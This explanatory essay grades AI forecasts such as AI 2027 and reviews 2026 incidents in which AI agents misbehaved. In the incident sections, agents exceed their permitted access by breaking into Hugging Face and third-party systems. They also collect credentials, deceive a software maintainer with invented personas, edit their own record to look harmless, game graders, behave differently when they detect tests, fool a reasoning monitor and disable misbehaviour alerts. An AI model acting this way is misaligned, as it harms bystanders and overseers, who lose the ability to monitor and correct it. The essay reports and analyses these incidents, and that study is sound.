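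Kokotajlo's *What 2026 Looks Like* (2021) has proved the most accurate of these forecasts. It describes the next five years one at a time, and he wrote it more than a year before ChatGPT came out. He foresaw training runs costing $100 million or more, a craze for chatbots, models that work through problems in written steps, and American restrictions on exports of AI chips. He underestimated progress at the board game Diplomacy. He expected AI to match human experts in 2025, but Meta's Cicero was already beating most human players in 2022. He also overestimated the threat from AI-generated propaganda. Second Thoughts, a blog that has checked the group's later predictions, quotes an *AI 2027* co-author acknowledging that such propaganda "hasn't been as effective as feared".

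### *AI 2027* and its first report card

Kokotajlo's reputation from the 2021 story helped draw attention to *AI 2027*. He published it in April 2025 with four co-authors, including the forecaster Eli Lifland and Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten. It follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, that uses its AI systems to speed up its own research. By March 2027 these systems write software better than the company's best engineers. They then improve each other until, by the end of the year, they far exceed people at everything. In one ending the AI kills nearly everyone by 2030, and in the other the company slows down in time and keeps control. The authors considered 2027 the most likely year for these advances, though their median dates were somewhat later.

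They graded the scenario's first nine months themselves. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, give these comparisons among others.

| Measure | Scenario | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue in 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| First AI company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
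| Leading company's head start over its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The clearest miss was on coding, where scores stood at 72% when the authors wrote and rose by 2.5 points instead of the 13 they expected. METR's "time horizon" measures how long a software task, in human working time, an AI can complete with a given reliability. The authors also found an error in a graph of it they had published. Progress had been 0.66 times as fast as the faulty graph showed, but 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of their model that led to superhuman coding by early 2027.

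The authors combined such results using a "pace of progress" multiplier. A score of 1 means that events are keeping up with the scenario, and if a change that should have taken six months takes twelve, the score is 0.5. They put progress at about 65% of the predicted pace, but the figure depends on the averaging method. Seven of the 15 quantitative predictions concerned computing power, which was mostly on schedule, so a simple average of all 15 gives 75% and the median is 84%. The authors were grading their own work and had an obvious motive to prefer 84%, but they averaged by category because they cared less about computing power than about what it produces. This gave between 58% and 66%.

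The forecasters had also overestimated how much AI was speeding up software research at the start of 2025. Their corrected estimate for the end of the year was about the same as their original estimate for the start. The speedup had grown during the year, but from a lower base than they had assumed. In comments on Second Thoughts, one author said this overestimate was the main reason they scored just 17% in that category.

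The scenario's takeoff, the period from fully automated coding to superintelligence, spans 2027, or 21 to 33 months after April 2025. At 65% of the scenario's pace, those figures are divided by 0.65 and become about 32 and 51 months, so the takeoff would run from December 2027 to June 2029. In July 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo added a note that raised the estimate of the pace to about 75%, and a month later their group put it at 70–90%.

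| Pace compared with the scenario | Takeoff begins | Takeoff ends |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | January 2027 | end of 2027 |
| 90% | March 2027 | April 2028 |
| 75% | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| 65% | December 2027 | June 2029 |

The division works only if the scenario has the right events in the right order and is wrong only about their speed. But a trend in revenue or test scores can continue for years without AI ever taking over AI research, in which case no multiplier will give the right date. The authors made a smaller correction. They expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow, and after allowing for this they moved the takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

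### Later, then earlier, then 2027 again

The authors' personal forecasts moved more than the multiplier did. During 2025 they became less sure that change was imminent. When they published a new model at the end of the year, their median dates for an "automated coder" moved out to late 2029 for Kokotajlo and early 2032 for Lifland. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a leading company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software.

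Both men then moved their forecasts back toward earlier dates. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains that METR's time horizons had been growing faster than the forecasters expected. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the horizons' doubling time from five and a half months to four. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 also impressed him so much that he lowered the bar for an automated coder from reliably completing tasks that take a person three years to tasks that take one. By August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) had added two more ways of estimating the date, one based on company revenue and the other on how much AI speeds up programmers. All three methods gave similar answers.

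| Published | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| By January 2026 | Automated coder | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

The last row is about a harder milestone, an AI so capable that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. Until November, even Kokotajlo had given only a 50% chance of reaching it before 2029. A study of Anthropic changed the group's minds more than anything else did.

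### METR's estimate

METR's researchers worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from August to October 2026. They interviewed about 15 staff and examined internal data, including results from unreleased models. They concluded that the company was improving its models at about twice its earlier rate, though they would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. Their main measurement used Anthropic's own index, which combines scores on many tests. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the index had climbed 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, though the data were also compatible with 1.5 to 2.8 times. METR's researchers guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. If so, AI contributed 0.72 of the extra 0.9 (0.8 × 0.9), and would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast by itself.

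In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that an AI-driven speed-up of 1.7 was five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given such a speed-up a chance of under 4%. All the forecasters now thought a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually all mental work before 2028. When they fed METR's figure into their model, its median for the superhuman researcher was February 2027, while simpler extrapolations ranged from mid-2027 to mid-2028.

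Much rests on this one measurement, and outsiders can check little of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR's researchers had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the headline estimate of 1.9 varied from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable analyses, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's researchers also warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress before late 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look faster. They gave little weight to employees' claims in informal polls that AI made them 12 times as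 productive.

Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reported that OpenAI published richer data two weeks later and found only a small increase in its own rate of progress on a similar measure. The two companies may differ, and Anthropic had some catching up to do. Part of the acceleration also predates the research assistance that worries forecasters. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) had already found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures by April and attributed it to "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

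The evidence was also not independent of the people it persuaded. METR and the AI Futures Project belong to the same small community. Mother Jones pointed out that Cotra now works at METR and is married to Christiano. One of the report's co-authors was also offered a job at Anthropic during the project and declined it. These ties do not suggest that the measurement is wrong. But METR, the AI Futures Project and Christiano were largely reacting to one body of evidence when they all grew more alarmed within a few days, so their reactions should not count as three separate confirmations.

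### Should the moving dates count against them?

From April 2025, the group's forecast date for takeoff moved towards the 2030s and then back to 2027. A good forecaster's dates ought to move when evidence arrives, and they should move unpredictably, because anyone who knows that next month's forecast will be earlier should make it earlier today. Critics of failed prophecies know a similar pattern, in which the end is always near and the date always changes. But the group's dates moved in both directions, and each time it published numbers and gave reasons that others could dispute, such as a faster doubling time. It also disclosed that its model had given a probability of under 4% to what METR found, and it listed possible explanations for the failure.

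They have also accepted corrections from hostile readers. The blogger titotal examined the computer model behind the original dates and called it "pretty bad", as quoted in Mowshowitz's *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*. The authors paid titotal a $500 bounty for finding the mistakes and agreed to fix most of them, but maintained that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility.

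The first objection to these forecasts is that they are hard to prove wrong. In August, Lifland's central 80% range for the automated coder ran from June 2027 to October 2070, so hardly anything that happens in the next few decades could contradict it. Kokotajlo's range ended in April 2030 and is much easier to test. The milestone has also changed, from a superhuman coder to an automated coder to a superhuman researcher, with a slightly different definition each time. The November forecast also assumes no deliberate slowdown, although the forecasters are campaigning for one. If governments or companies do slow down and 2027 passes uneventfully, the forecasters can legitimately say that the condition was not met, but nobody will be able to tell whether they had been right.

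They may also have changed their views too much in November. When a noisy measurement reports a result that a model gave less than a 4% chance, either the measurement or the model may be wrong. If METR was five times as likely to report a speed-up this large when it was real as when it was not, a prior of 4% should rise to about 17%. Reaching 50% would require a ratio of about 24. They had other evidence and may not have fully trusted their model, so this does not prove that they overreacted, but it does show how much they relied on METR's judgement about evidence that the public cannot see.

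Zvi Mowshowitz, who shares most of the group's fears, made almost the opposite complaint. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, he pointed out that Anthropic had reported a speed-up of at least 1.5x about six weeks before METR did, so forecasters who needed METR to convince them had been slow. In a later post, he said the change was in the right direction but worried that some people were taking it too far, and put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

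On balance, the record looks more like honest updating than evasion, because the authors keep publishing numbers that could count against them. Their November forecast will be tested within 13 months, but the result won't settle much. If AI does outperform experts at virtually everything before 2028, that would favour an author who gave it a 65% chance over one who gave it 35% by less than two to one. It would be a much stronger reason to trust either of them over someone who gave it 2%.

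### How others did

Most other forecasters expected slower AI progress than *AI 2027* did, and were less accurate. Todd's October 2026 review ranks superforecasters and the general public as the least accurate, with AI experts somewhat better but still expecting progress to be too slow. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve an open problem comparable to the Millennium Prize Problems was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI's solution to one of the Millennium Prize Problems less than two years after the survey. Company leaders expected slightly faster progress than occurred. Someone who assumed that whatever they promised within six months would take six to 18 months would have forecast well.

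*AI 2027* was one of the most accurate forecasts in this comparison, though it underestimated revenue. It predicted that the largest AI company would have annualised revenue of $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was around $65 billion. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, is not a longtermist but was one of the few people to predict the progress in mathematics, a forecast that the critic Gary Marcus called "pure fantasy" in 2025. Todd shares the movement's outlook, but his own forecasts were too slow. Early in 2026, a METR employee complained in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that month-old forecasts for software engineering already looked much too conservative.

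A survey by the AI Digest, a newsletter, gives a fairer picture of the wider community because it scored everyone who entered, not only those who later became famous. Epoch AI describes the 421 participants as mostly early in their careers. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that this would turn out extremely badly, for example through human extinction. They forecast the coming year's AI test scores well but were less accurate about AI's effects in the world.

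| Question for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | about 0.6% |
| OpenAI raises its rating for help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons to "high" | 30% chance | it did |

The participants overestimated some developments and underestimated others. They expected more public alarm than there was, perhaps because their friends were alarmed, and the concerned group in the 2022 tournament made a similar mistake. But the participants underestimated how much money AI would earn, and OpenAI judged its models dangerous in the hands of would-be weapon makers sooner than they expected. Among these participants, who all more or less agreed that AI was important, those who expected human-level machines by 2030 were no more accurate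 in forecasting a single year's events than those who expected them later, and may have been slightly less so.

The survey is also connected to the movement, because the AI Futures Project helped write the analysis. Todd has ties to the movement too. Few independent gradings of *AI 2027* exist, even though many people have read it. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, contributed dates to the original project, and its dates were the most conservative. In FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026), one of those forecasters admits that the scenario had seemed far-fetched at the time and that many details now looked "scarily close" to reality, but moves the company's date for superhuman coders only from 2032 to 2031. *AI 2027 Tracker*, by someone in Hamburg with no ties to the scenario's authors, uses AI agents to track its predictions. The tracker's author thinks the scenario may have the dates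 wrong but does a great job of outlining the forces at work.

The most useful outside check, Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, is much less favourable. It compares *AI 2027* with data on the work that AI does inside AI companies. According to the original scenario, AI should by now complete software tasks that take a person months. On real research tasks at OpenAI, however, it reached 80% reliability only for tasks of about 16 minutes, even after Naam adjusted the figure upwards for badly specified assignments. At Google, the figure was about nine minutes. Naam concludes that *AI 2027* overestimated the length of real tasks more than a hundredfold. Its authors had always acknowledged that real work might lag behind tests, but nobody had expected such a large gap.

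Exponential growth could close a hundredfold gap in about seven doublings, or a little over two years if task length doubles every four months. But Naam also found that OpenAI's real-world figure grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the scenario or METR's trend would imply, in which case the gap is widening. This matters more than a missed test score because the scenario's catastrophe depends on AI taking over actual research. METR's estimate and Naam's data can both be right if AI greatly speeds up human researchers but still fails at much of the work they would like to hand over completely.

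### What such scores can't show

If 20 people each publish a scenario with a one in ten chance of looking impressive five years later, there is an 88% chance that at least one of them will. This is a reason to discount Kokotajlo's *What 2026 Looks Like*, which few people outside the field read until it had begun to come true. It applies much less to *AI 2027*, which was famous from the week it appeared. Kokotajlo had already been singled out for his first success, so the second forecast was a fair test of whether he could repeat it. A fair test of the movement would also have to include its less successful forecasters. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who had earlier worked for Bankman-Fried's Future Fund, wrote *Situational Awareness* in 2024 and was as widely read as Kokotajlo. He predicted annualised AI revenue of $100 billion by mid-2026. One grading, *How did Leopold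 do*, called this his clearest miss, because the best figure its author could find was $60 billion.

Scores also cover only the forecasts that someone made precise. *AI 2027* forecast that AI agents would be impressive but unreliable. Its authors reasonably marked this as broadly accurate, but it would have been hard to mark it wrong. Readers can also be generous in matching a story to real events. In the scenario, OpenBrain sidelines or dismisses employees who sympathise with AI safety. FutureSearch compared this with the Pentagon's decision in February 2026 to designate the whole of Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Both involve a political turn against people who worry about safety, but planning for the first would not have prepared a reader for the second. FutureSearch's forecaster conceded that a story's accuracy is hard to measure.

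The most alarming statements tend to be among the least precise. Mother Jones reported that in November 2026 Christiano saw "a reasonable chance" of a disaster within six months that would kill very large numbers of people or overthrow the government. This forecast has a clear deadline but no clear probability. If May 2027 passes safely, anyone who took "reasonable" to mean 10% will trust Christiano's judgement only slightly less, while anyone who took it to mean 50% will trust it much less.

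Nearly all of the successful forecasts concern how fast AI would improve, how much it would cost and how much it would earn. Forecasts of harm are rarer in this record, and the early ones did badly. The date Yudkowsky gave for extinction by nanotechnology has passed, and the effects of propaganda, a milder harm, were less severe than Kokotajlo feared. The forecast about OpenAI's weapons rating did better, but that rating records the company's judgement of what its model could help someone do, not harm that has occurred. As the previous section explained, accuracy on short-range questions in the tournament had almost no connection with estimates of long-term risk. The same distinction applies to the two halves of *AI 2027*. Its record so far gives some reason to trust its forecasts of how soon companies might build an AI that can do research without people. Whether such an AI would then deceive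 its makers and kill them depends on how AI systems behave, and revenue figures and coding scores are no evidence about that either way.

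## Whether the predicted dangers have appeared in real systems

Longtermists and people close to them predicted how capable AI systems would misbehave long before *AI 2027* described machines that deceive their makers. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that, without special precautions, a robot built to play chess would resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and gather resources regardless of the harm to others. Nobody would need to program it to do this, because being switched off would stop it from winning games and more computing power would help it win more.

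Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) extended the argument to almost any goal. Whether an AI's goal is to cure cancer or make paperclips, it will do better if it keeps running, keeps the same goal and controls more resources. Bostrom also warned about badly specified goals, giving the example of an AI that makes people smile by paralysing their faces into permanent grins. Finally, he described a "treacherous turn". An AI that people can still shut down has a reason to behave well during tests, whatever it will do once it is stronger, so good test results may be weak evidence of safety.

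### Predictions from outside the movement

Concern about badly specified goals predates longtermism. In 1960, the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in *Science* that anyone who hands a task to a machine they cannot easily interrupt should be sure they have given it the purpose they really want.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), by Joel Lehman and many colleagues, collects researchers' stories from decades of simulated evolution going wrong. In one, the biologist Charles Ofria measured how fast digital organisms copied themselves in a separate test environment, and tried to remove any that copied too fast. The organisms evolved to detect the test and stop copying during it. They had no plan and no understanding of Ofria, so a system can behave differently under test without the scheming that Bostrom described.

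Security researchers had foreseen other parts of the problem. In 1973, Butler Lampson asked how to stop an untrusted program from leaking information through channels not designed for communication.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) brought many of these concerns into mainstream machine learning. Its authors, who worked at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, included Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, so it counts only partly as an outside source. Longtermists added the general claim that systems with almost any goal would seek power and resist interference, and that this behaviour would get worse as systems became more capable. The incidents of 2026 are a better test of that claim than of the older claim about badly specified goals, which already had plenty of support.

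### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills on 898 problems that each required an agent to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI meant the agents to work alone and offline, but they left messages for each other in a service they shared, found a way onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for solutions. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents obtained a limited amount of private data from Hugging Face and later gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters.

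This fits the prediction about badly specified goals well. OpenAI names cheating as a primary cause. It found that complex cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that the training had then reinforced it. Most of the agents involved already had the right answer, but some had read online that the grader would also check how they got it. They kept attacking Hugging Face for days to satisfy that check, which OpenAI's version of the test did not include.

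Impossible tasks made things worse. The test included 198 problems that no OpenAI model had ever solved. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the problems that agents discussed on their message board.

Some agents came closest to behaving like Omohundro's robot when they stopped working on their own problems and began collecting passwords and access that might be useful to the group. Other agents read the same messages and refused to take part, and a few took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data. The refusals don't contradict Omohundro, who made an exception for special precautions, but they do count against the stronger view that any sufficiently capable system will behave like the robot.

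OpenAI attributes the behaviour mostly to what the models learned in training. It believes, for example, that the unauthorised messages came from training in which agents were allowed to cooperate. In Omohundro's explanation, by contrast, the robot works out for itself that resources are useful. Better training may remove the behaviour if it is mainly a habit that training rewarded, but if it follows from having a hard goal and enough ability, it will tend to return as models improve. The agents' written reasoning gives some support to both explanations.

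A simpler account is that OpenAI failed to take ordinary care. Its staff had noticed the messages and the forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not know about the message board. The company had not applied the safeguards it uses for customers. When it later tested the models in the customer version of ChatGPT, their tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. It also calculated that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, published a 91-page analysis, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI had asked them to look only at the events of 7 to 13 July, so the public must rely mainly on OpenAI's account of what happened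 in training.

### Anthropic's change of mind

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported on 30 July that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. In September, after a search of about 481 million transcripts, the company added a fourth incident, from January. In all four, the instructions told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error in the test had left it connected.

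The incidents at first seemed to fit the simpler account, and Anthropic described them as closer to operational failures. The models appeared to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the exercise. By September Anthropic had withdrawn that interpretation and conceded that it should not have relied so heavily on what the models said they believed.

The worst case involved Claude Mythos 5, a powerful model that Anthropic offers only to selected organisations. The model published malicious software in a public code library, and 15 systems installed it. It used a password from one of them to enter a security company's database. It also wanted an email account, which it could not open without a phone number, so it tried to buy a number with payment credentials and went looking for cryptocurrency. The model was seeking resources as a means to an end, though on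 a small scale and to complete its assigned task.

Anthropic tested the claim that the model mistakenly believed the internet was not real by replaying the episode with changes. Clearer signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to mention possible harm but did not meaningfully change what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of the model that saw the same evidence without the task history were much more likely to recognise it as a sign of a real system. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning was biased towards whatever allowed it to continue, and that the model pursued the task recklessly.

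The other models behaved differently. Claude Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company but treated it as a legitimate target, partly because the company shared a name with the fictional one. The model was much less likely to go ahead when there were hints that nobody had authorised the attack. An internal research model stopped as soon as it identified its surroundings as real, although it usually carried on when Anthropic replayed the episode. The early version of Opus 4.6 in the fourth incident broke into outside systems after it had tried and failed to abandon the task, which is nearly the opposite of refusing to be switched off.

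In all four cases, Anthropic found no sign of coordination, attempts to evade oversight, or goals beyond the task. It regards the behaviour as a more severe form of faults it already knew about. But it found that a monitor designed to read the models' reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 attack, because the monitor also accepted the model's argument that everything was simulated. A system whose mistaken reasoning also misleads its overseers could be dangerous even if it has no intention of hiding anything.

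### The British test

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body, so its evidence does not depend on a company's account of itself. In late July it found that agents in one of its hacking tests had acted against real people and organisations. The institute's *Incident Report* counts 19 such actions in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

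In the most serious run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. When someone publicly challenged the code, the model edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and the institute found no resulting harm. The institute wrote that this kind of deception, used to pursue a goal without any instruction to deceive, had until recently been "largely theoretical".

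The institute accepts part of the blame. It had deliberately left internet access on and the developers' safety filters off, and nobody had told the agents not to use the internet against real people. In some runs, faulty instructions made the task appear to have no permitted solution. In others, the agent had everything it needed to solve the task properly and misbehaved anyway.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, then tested how much the model's mistaken belief explained the attack. They replayed the attack in a simulation and added up to 16 pieces of information to the summary of past work the model relied on, all indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. With all 16 added, the model usually said, when asked separately, that an attack would harm a real person, but it still attacked every time.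 When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. An explicit prohibition therefore worked much better than knowledge of the harm, but a 12% failure rate would be alarming in any system with access to something important.

They also ran eight models through 100 invented scenarios of the same general kind.

| Model | Runs with an attempt to deliver malicious code | Main reason it gave when it held back |
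|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5's clean record is less reassuring than Opus 5.5's because GPT-5.5 held back mostly when an attack looked too difficult. The attack rate rose with each OpenAI model, from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, which is consistent with the longtermists' argument about capability. Anthropic's models improved after Mythos 5, so the trend may not be inevitable.

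That improvement may be partly illusory. Mythos 5 raised the possibility in only 2% of runs that someone was testing its alignment, while the newer Anthropic models did so far more often. Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell whether the newer models were better behaved or just better at recognising the test. GPT-6 Astra presents a different problem. It stated in 89% of runs that the results it was getting were fabricated, and it might have been more careful if it had thought they were real.

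The prediction that systems would behave differently when tested has partly come true. Models detect tests, and this seems to affect their behaviour. Anthropic also found that Mythos 5 was more likely to acknowledge possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answer. These findings do not show that a model is hiding a long-term plan, which is what Bostrom feared, but they weaken the evidence against such a plan.

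### Carelessness as an explanation

Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, thinks people have lumped together quite different failures. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, he points out that OpenAI's agents found a way out, Anthropic connected its tests to the internet by accident, and the institute did so on purpose. In all three cases, he says, nobody was monitoring. Critics of the industry also blame the companies' security lapses, according to Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026).

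They are right that poor monitoring let the behaviour reach the outside world. Competent monitoring would probably have stopped all three sets of incidents early. But poor monitoring does not explain why the agents attacked anyone, and other models under similar conditions often did not. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that when Anthropic replayed the British test from one point, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. The test conditions were the same, so the difference must come from the models.

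Tests of hacking skill may also bring out behaviour that is rare elsewhere, because the models are told to attack something. At least one case arose outside such tests. Anthropic (2026) describes an autonomous agent that offered code to a widely used software library and, when a volunteer rejected it, published a personal attack on him to make him change his mind.

### Resisting interference

The evidence is weakest for the prediction that matters most to longtermists, that AI systems will resist attempts to stop or correct them. The agents in the British test did not try to break out of the institute's secure environment or attack its systems. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, by Souly, Kirk and colleagues, reports that the institute tested four leading models as coding assistants and found no confirmed case of them sabotaging safety research. In later tests, however, UK AISI found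 that an early Mythos model continued with sabotage about twice as often as Opus 4.6 did, although Opus 4.7 did not seem to have the same problem.

The best candidate so far for such a danger came from OpenAI in October 2026. During two internal coding tasks, its agents weakened the system that watches for misbehaviour and turned off some of its alerts. *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior* (Ghaffary, 2026) reports that the company had no "satisfying explanation" and was investigating whether its models tend to avoid monitoring more widely. An agent might disable an alarm because it got in the way of its work, much as Mythos 5 attacked a maintainer, and Omohundro's argument requires no stronger motive. Two cases are still too few to show a general tendency, and they fall well short of the findings about self-copying and avoiding shutdown that sceptics in the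 2023 debate said would worry them.

### Warnings that came early

Some predicted dangers did not appear when expected. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that wrote fairly convincing paragraphs, and withheld the full version because it feared people would use it for fake news, impersonation and spam. Amodei and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, were among the company's leaders at the time. Anima Anandkumar, a machine-learning researcher at Caltech and Nvidia, accused OpenAI of spreading fear and making the work impossible to reproduce. OpenAI released larger versions in stages. In August two recent Brown University graduates built their own copy with about $50,000 of computing, and in November OpenAI published the full model and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

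GPT-2 now looks harmless, and far better models have not produced the flood of effective propaganda that many people expected. Still, the caution was defensible. OpenAI did not know what people would do with the model, presented the delayed release as an experiment, and chose the option it could reverse. The decision held up other researchers' work for nine months and made the next company claim that a product was too dangerous to release somewhat less credible.

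The 2023 warnings about AI and biological weapons supported limits on what anyone could publish. In June, the MIT biologist Kevin Esvelt and colleagues reported that chatbots had given students without scientific training the names of potential pandemic pathogens and advice on obtaining them. In October, Esvelt and another group of colleagues removed the safeguards from Llama 2, Meta's freely available model, and warned that releasing future models freely would give many more people access to such pathogens. Neither study compared its participants with people who had only a search engine, so neither could show how much the AI had added.

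Studies that compared people with and without access to AI models found little difference. RAND, an American research institute, reported in January 2024 that access to language models made no statistically significant difference to the quality of teams' plans for a biological attack. OpenAI's trial that month, with 100 participants, found at most a mild improvement. In the summer of 2025, the research organisation Active Site had 153 novices attempt laboratory tasks related to making a virus. About 5% of those with AI models and 7% of those with only the internet completed the core tasks, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

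The claim that the open models of 2023 already made a serious difference therefore looks wrong. The warning about future models has held up better. In May 2025 Anthropic put stricter protections on a new model because it could no longer rule out that the model would help a novice make such weapons, and OpenAI soon gave its own models a "high" rating. Both companies had commercial reasons to avoid these judgements.

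The warning that people could remove the safeguards from open models was also sound. According to UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work*, filtering dangerous material out of the training data of freely available protein models is effective protection, but further training may undo it. It was therefore reasonable in 2023 to study the problem and prepare for stronger systems. A ban on models like Llama 2 would have been much harder to justify, because its drawbacks would have been immediate and the studies had not measured its benefit.

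### From misbehaviour to extinction

The incidents of 2026 should increase readers' trust in the longtermists' account of how AI goes wrong. Longtermists expected capable systems to cheat, to gain access as a means to an end, and to disregard harm to bystanders, and all of these have now happened outside staged demonstrations. People who expected AI systems simply to do as they were told were wrong. Security researchers were also right to expect any untrusted program to find gaps in its confinement, and they did not need a theory of superintelligence to predict this.

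It is much harder to estimate the probability of extinction from these incidents. Suppose two people both think there is a 50% chance that capable AI will misbehave in these ways, but one thinks such misbehaviour would lead to extinction 2% of the time and the other 20%. Their estimates of the risk are 1% and 10%. If the incidents convince both that the misbehaviour is certain, their estimates rise to 2% and 20%, still a tenfold difference. These numbers are invented, but the incidents would leave most of the disagreement intact between any two people who differ mainly about how likely misbehaviour is to lead to extinction.

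The incidents provide some evidence about that second step, but it is mixed. Ordinary safeguards greatly reduced the misbehaviour, some agents refused to join in, and the British institute shut down its test within about an hour of discovering the problem. But a model's bad reasoning fooled a monitor, and OpenAI took more than a week to discover that its agents had begun stealing passwords from Hugging Face's systems. An AI that killed everyone would have to keep pursuing some aim against determined opposition from people who knew about it, and no agent in these cases came close to doing that.

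The incidents also do not show that people who understand the danger are the right people to control the technology. Anthropic has closer personal ties to the longtermist movement than any other leading AI company, and its staff had studied these failures for years. Yet it trained the model that behaved worst in the British tests, and its own checks before release did not reveal how severe the problem was.

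## What surveys say about whose views are represented

An organisation with no right to decide might gain that right if the people affected agreed, and surveys are the cheapest way to look for signs of agreement. Pollsters can find out whether people share a worry, but not whether the worry is justified. They can also find out how closely a group resembles the population its decisions affect, and how far people trust a company or a president. Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?*, commenting on a September 2026 poll about extinction, warned against treating the majority as a good guide to reality on that question.

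Polls are also poor evidence that people would accept a particular body's authority. People who answer them often haven't heard the opposing case, choose among options someone else wrote, and know their answers will have no consequences. Majority support wouldn't meet Estlund's standard either, since reasonable opponents could still reject the justification for a popular policy. Polls are better at ruling consent out, since a body that three-quarters of the public distrust can hardly claim to govern with their agreement.

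### Who belongs to effective altruism

In 2024, 2,078 people answered the effective altruism movement's own survey. Forlini drew from it a profile that supports the case made by the movement's opponents. Respondents were 32.4 years old on average, 68.8% were male and 75% were white. Politically, 70% placed themselves on the left and 4.5% on the right. Of those who named a university, almost 80% had attended one ranked in the world's top 200, and almost 30% one in the top 25. A quarter of respondents were vegan.

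It is unclear how representative the survey was, because nobody knows the movement's true composition. About 40% fewer people took part than in 2022. The figures also describe ordinary members, who may be quite different from the people with a claim to authority, such as METR's staff or Anthropic's trustees.

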